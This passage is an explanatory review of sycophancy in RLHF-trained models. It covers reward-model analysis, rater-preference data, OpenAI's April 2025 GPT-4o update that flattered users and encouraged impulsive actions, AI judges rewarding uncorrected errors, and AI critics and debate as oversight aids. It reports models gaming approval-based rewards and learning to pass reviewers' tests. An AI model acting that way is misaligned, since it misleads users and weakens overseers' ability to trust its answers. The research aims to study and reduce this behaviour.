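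Yet training Claude 2 against this reward model increased some kinds of flattery and not others, and selecting the best of several ordinary answers reduced two of the kinds measured. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) how flattery can either increase or decrease. If a user has made a mistake, very light training makes the model agree more often only if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. As training gets heavier, the effect depends increasingly on the highest-scoring agreeing answers and the highest-scoring corrections.

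In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and a tenth of those agreeing answers are absurd. Raters choose an ordinary agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time, but an absurd one only 5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, ordinary agreeing answers score 0.20 above a correction and absurd ones 2.94 below it. Agreeing answers score 0.11 below a correction on average, so very light training makes the model agree slightly less. But training with the usual drift penalty β set to 0.1 almost eliminates the absurd answers and multiplies the odds of an ordinary agreeing answer against a correction by about 7.4. The model then agrees with the mistake 74% of the time, even though raters only slightly preferred ordinary agreement to a correction.

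Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they generated several new answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim, but this requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training.

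### Flattery and users' feedback

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, which is first in the table. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

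| User's claim | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Website users (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a moral claim was wrong, the crowdworkers mostly stopped favouring agreement, but the website users favoured it even more. As the claims became more consequential, the website users' preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

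Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. The last row of the table is consistent with this, but it isn't a proper test, because the three datasets contain different prompts and answers, and overall the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the website users did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, so the effect of these preferences on a finished model is unknown.

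Paid raters have instructions about what makes an answer good, but a user who clicks thumbs-up may only mean that they liked the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

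OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. Users in a trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The incident shows that optimising for approval can make a widely used model worse, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The model became less likely to tell users things they didn't want to hear, though it probably didn't lose any knowledge. People could recognise the problem once the model was in wide use. No tester had explicitly reported flattery before the release, but within two days of completing it, OpenAI could tell that the model wasn't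 behaving as it should.

Flattery can come from the prompt as well as from ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues increased unwarranted agreement in 14 models, without further training, by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 across models.

AI raters can encourage flattery too. The same researchers picked 20 appealing values that seemed likely to lead an AI judge to reward flattery, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on such ratings agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, given that the researchers picked the values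 to produce one.

### Can AI critiques help raters?

Another approach is to keep the human rater and add an AI critic that points out possible mistakes. This could work because checking an alleged flaw is often easier than finding one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

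Debate is another way to help raters. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. But in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance for raters don't test it on subtle, misleading errors. An AI critic that catches ordinary bugs may do less well on code from a model that has learned to pass the tests reviewers usually write. DeepSeek's proof-writing system comes closer to testing this, because its AI graders had to find mistakes by a model that was being trained against them. But those graders eventually replaced the human raters, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped people who still had to make the final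 judgement.
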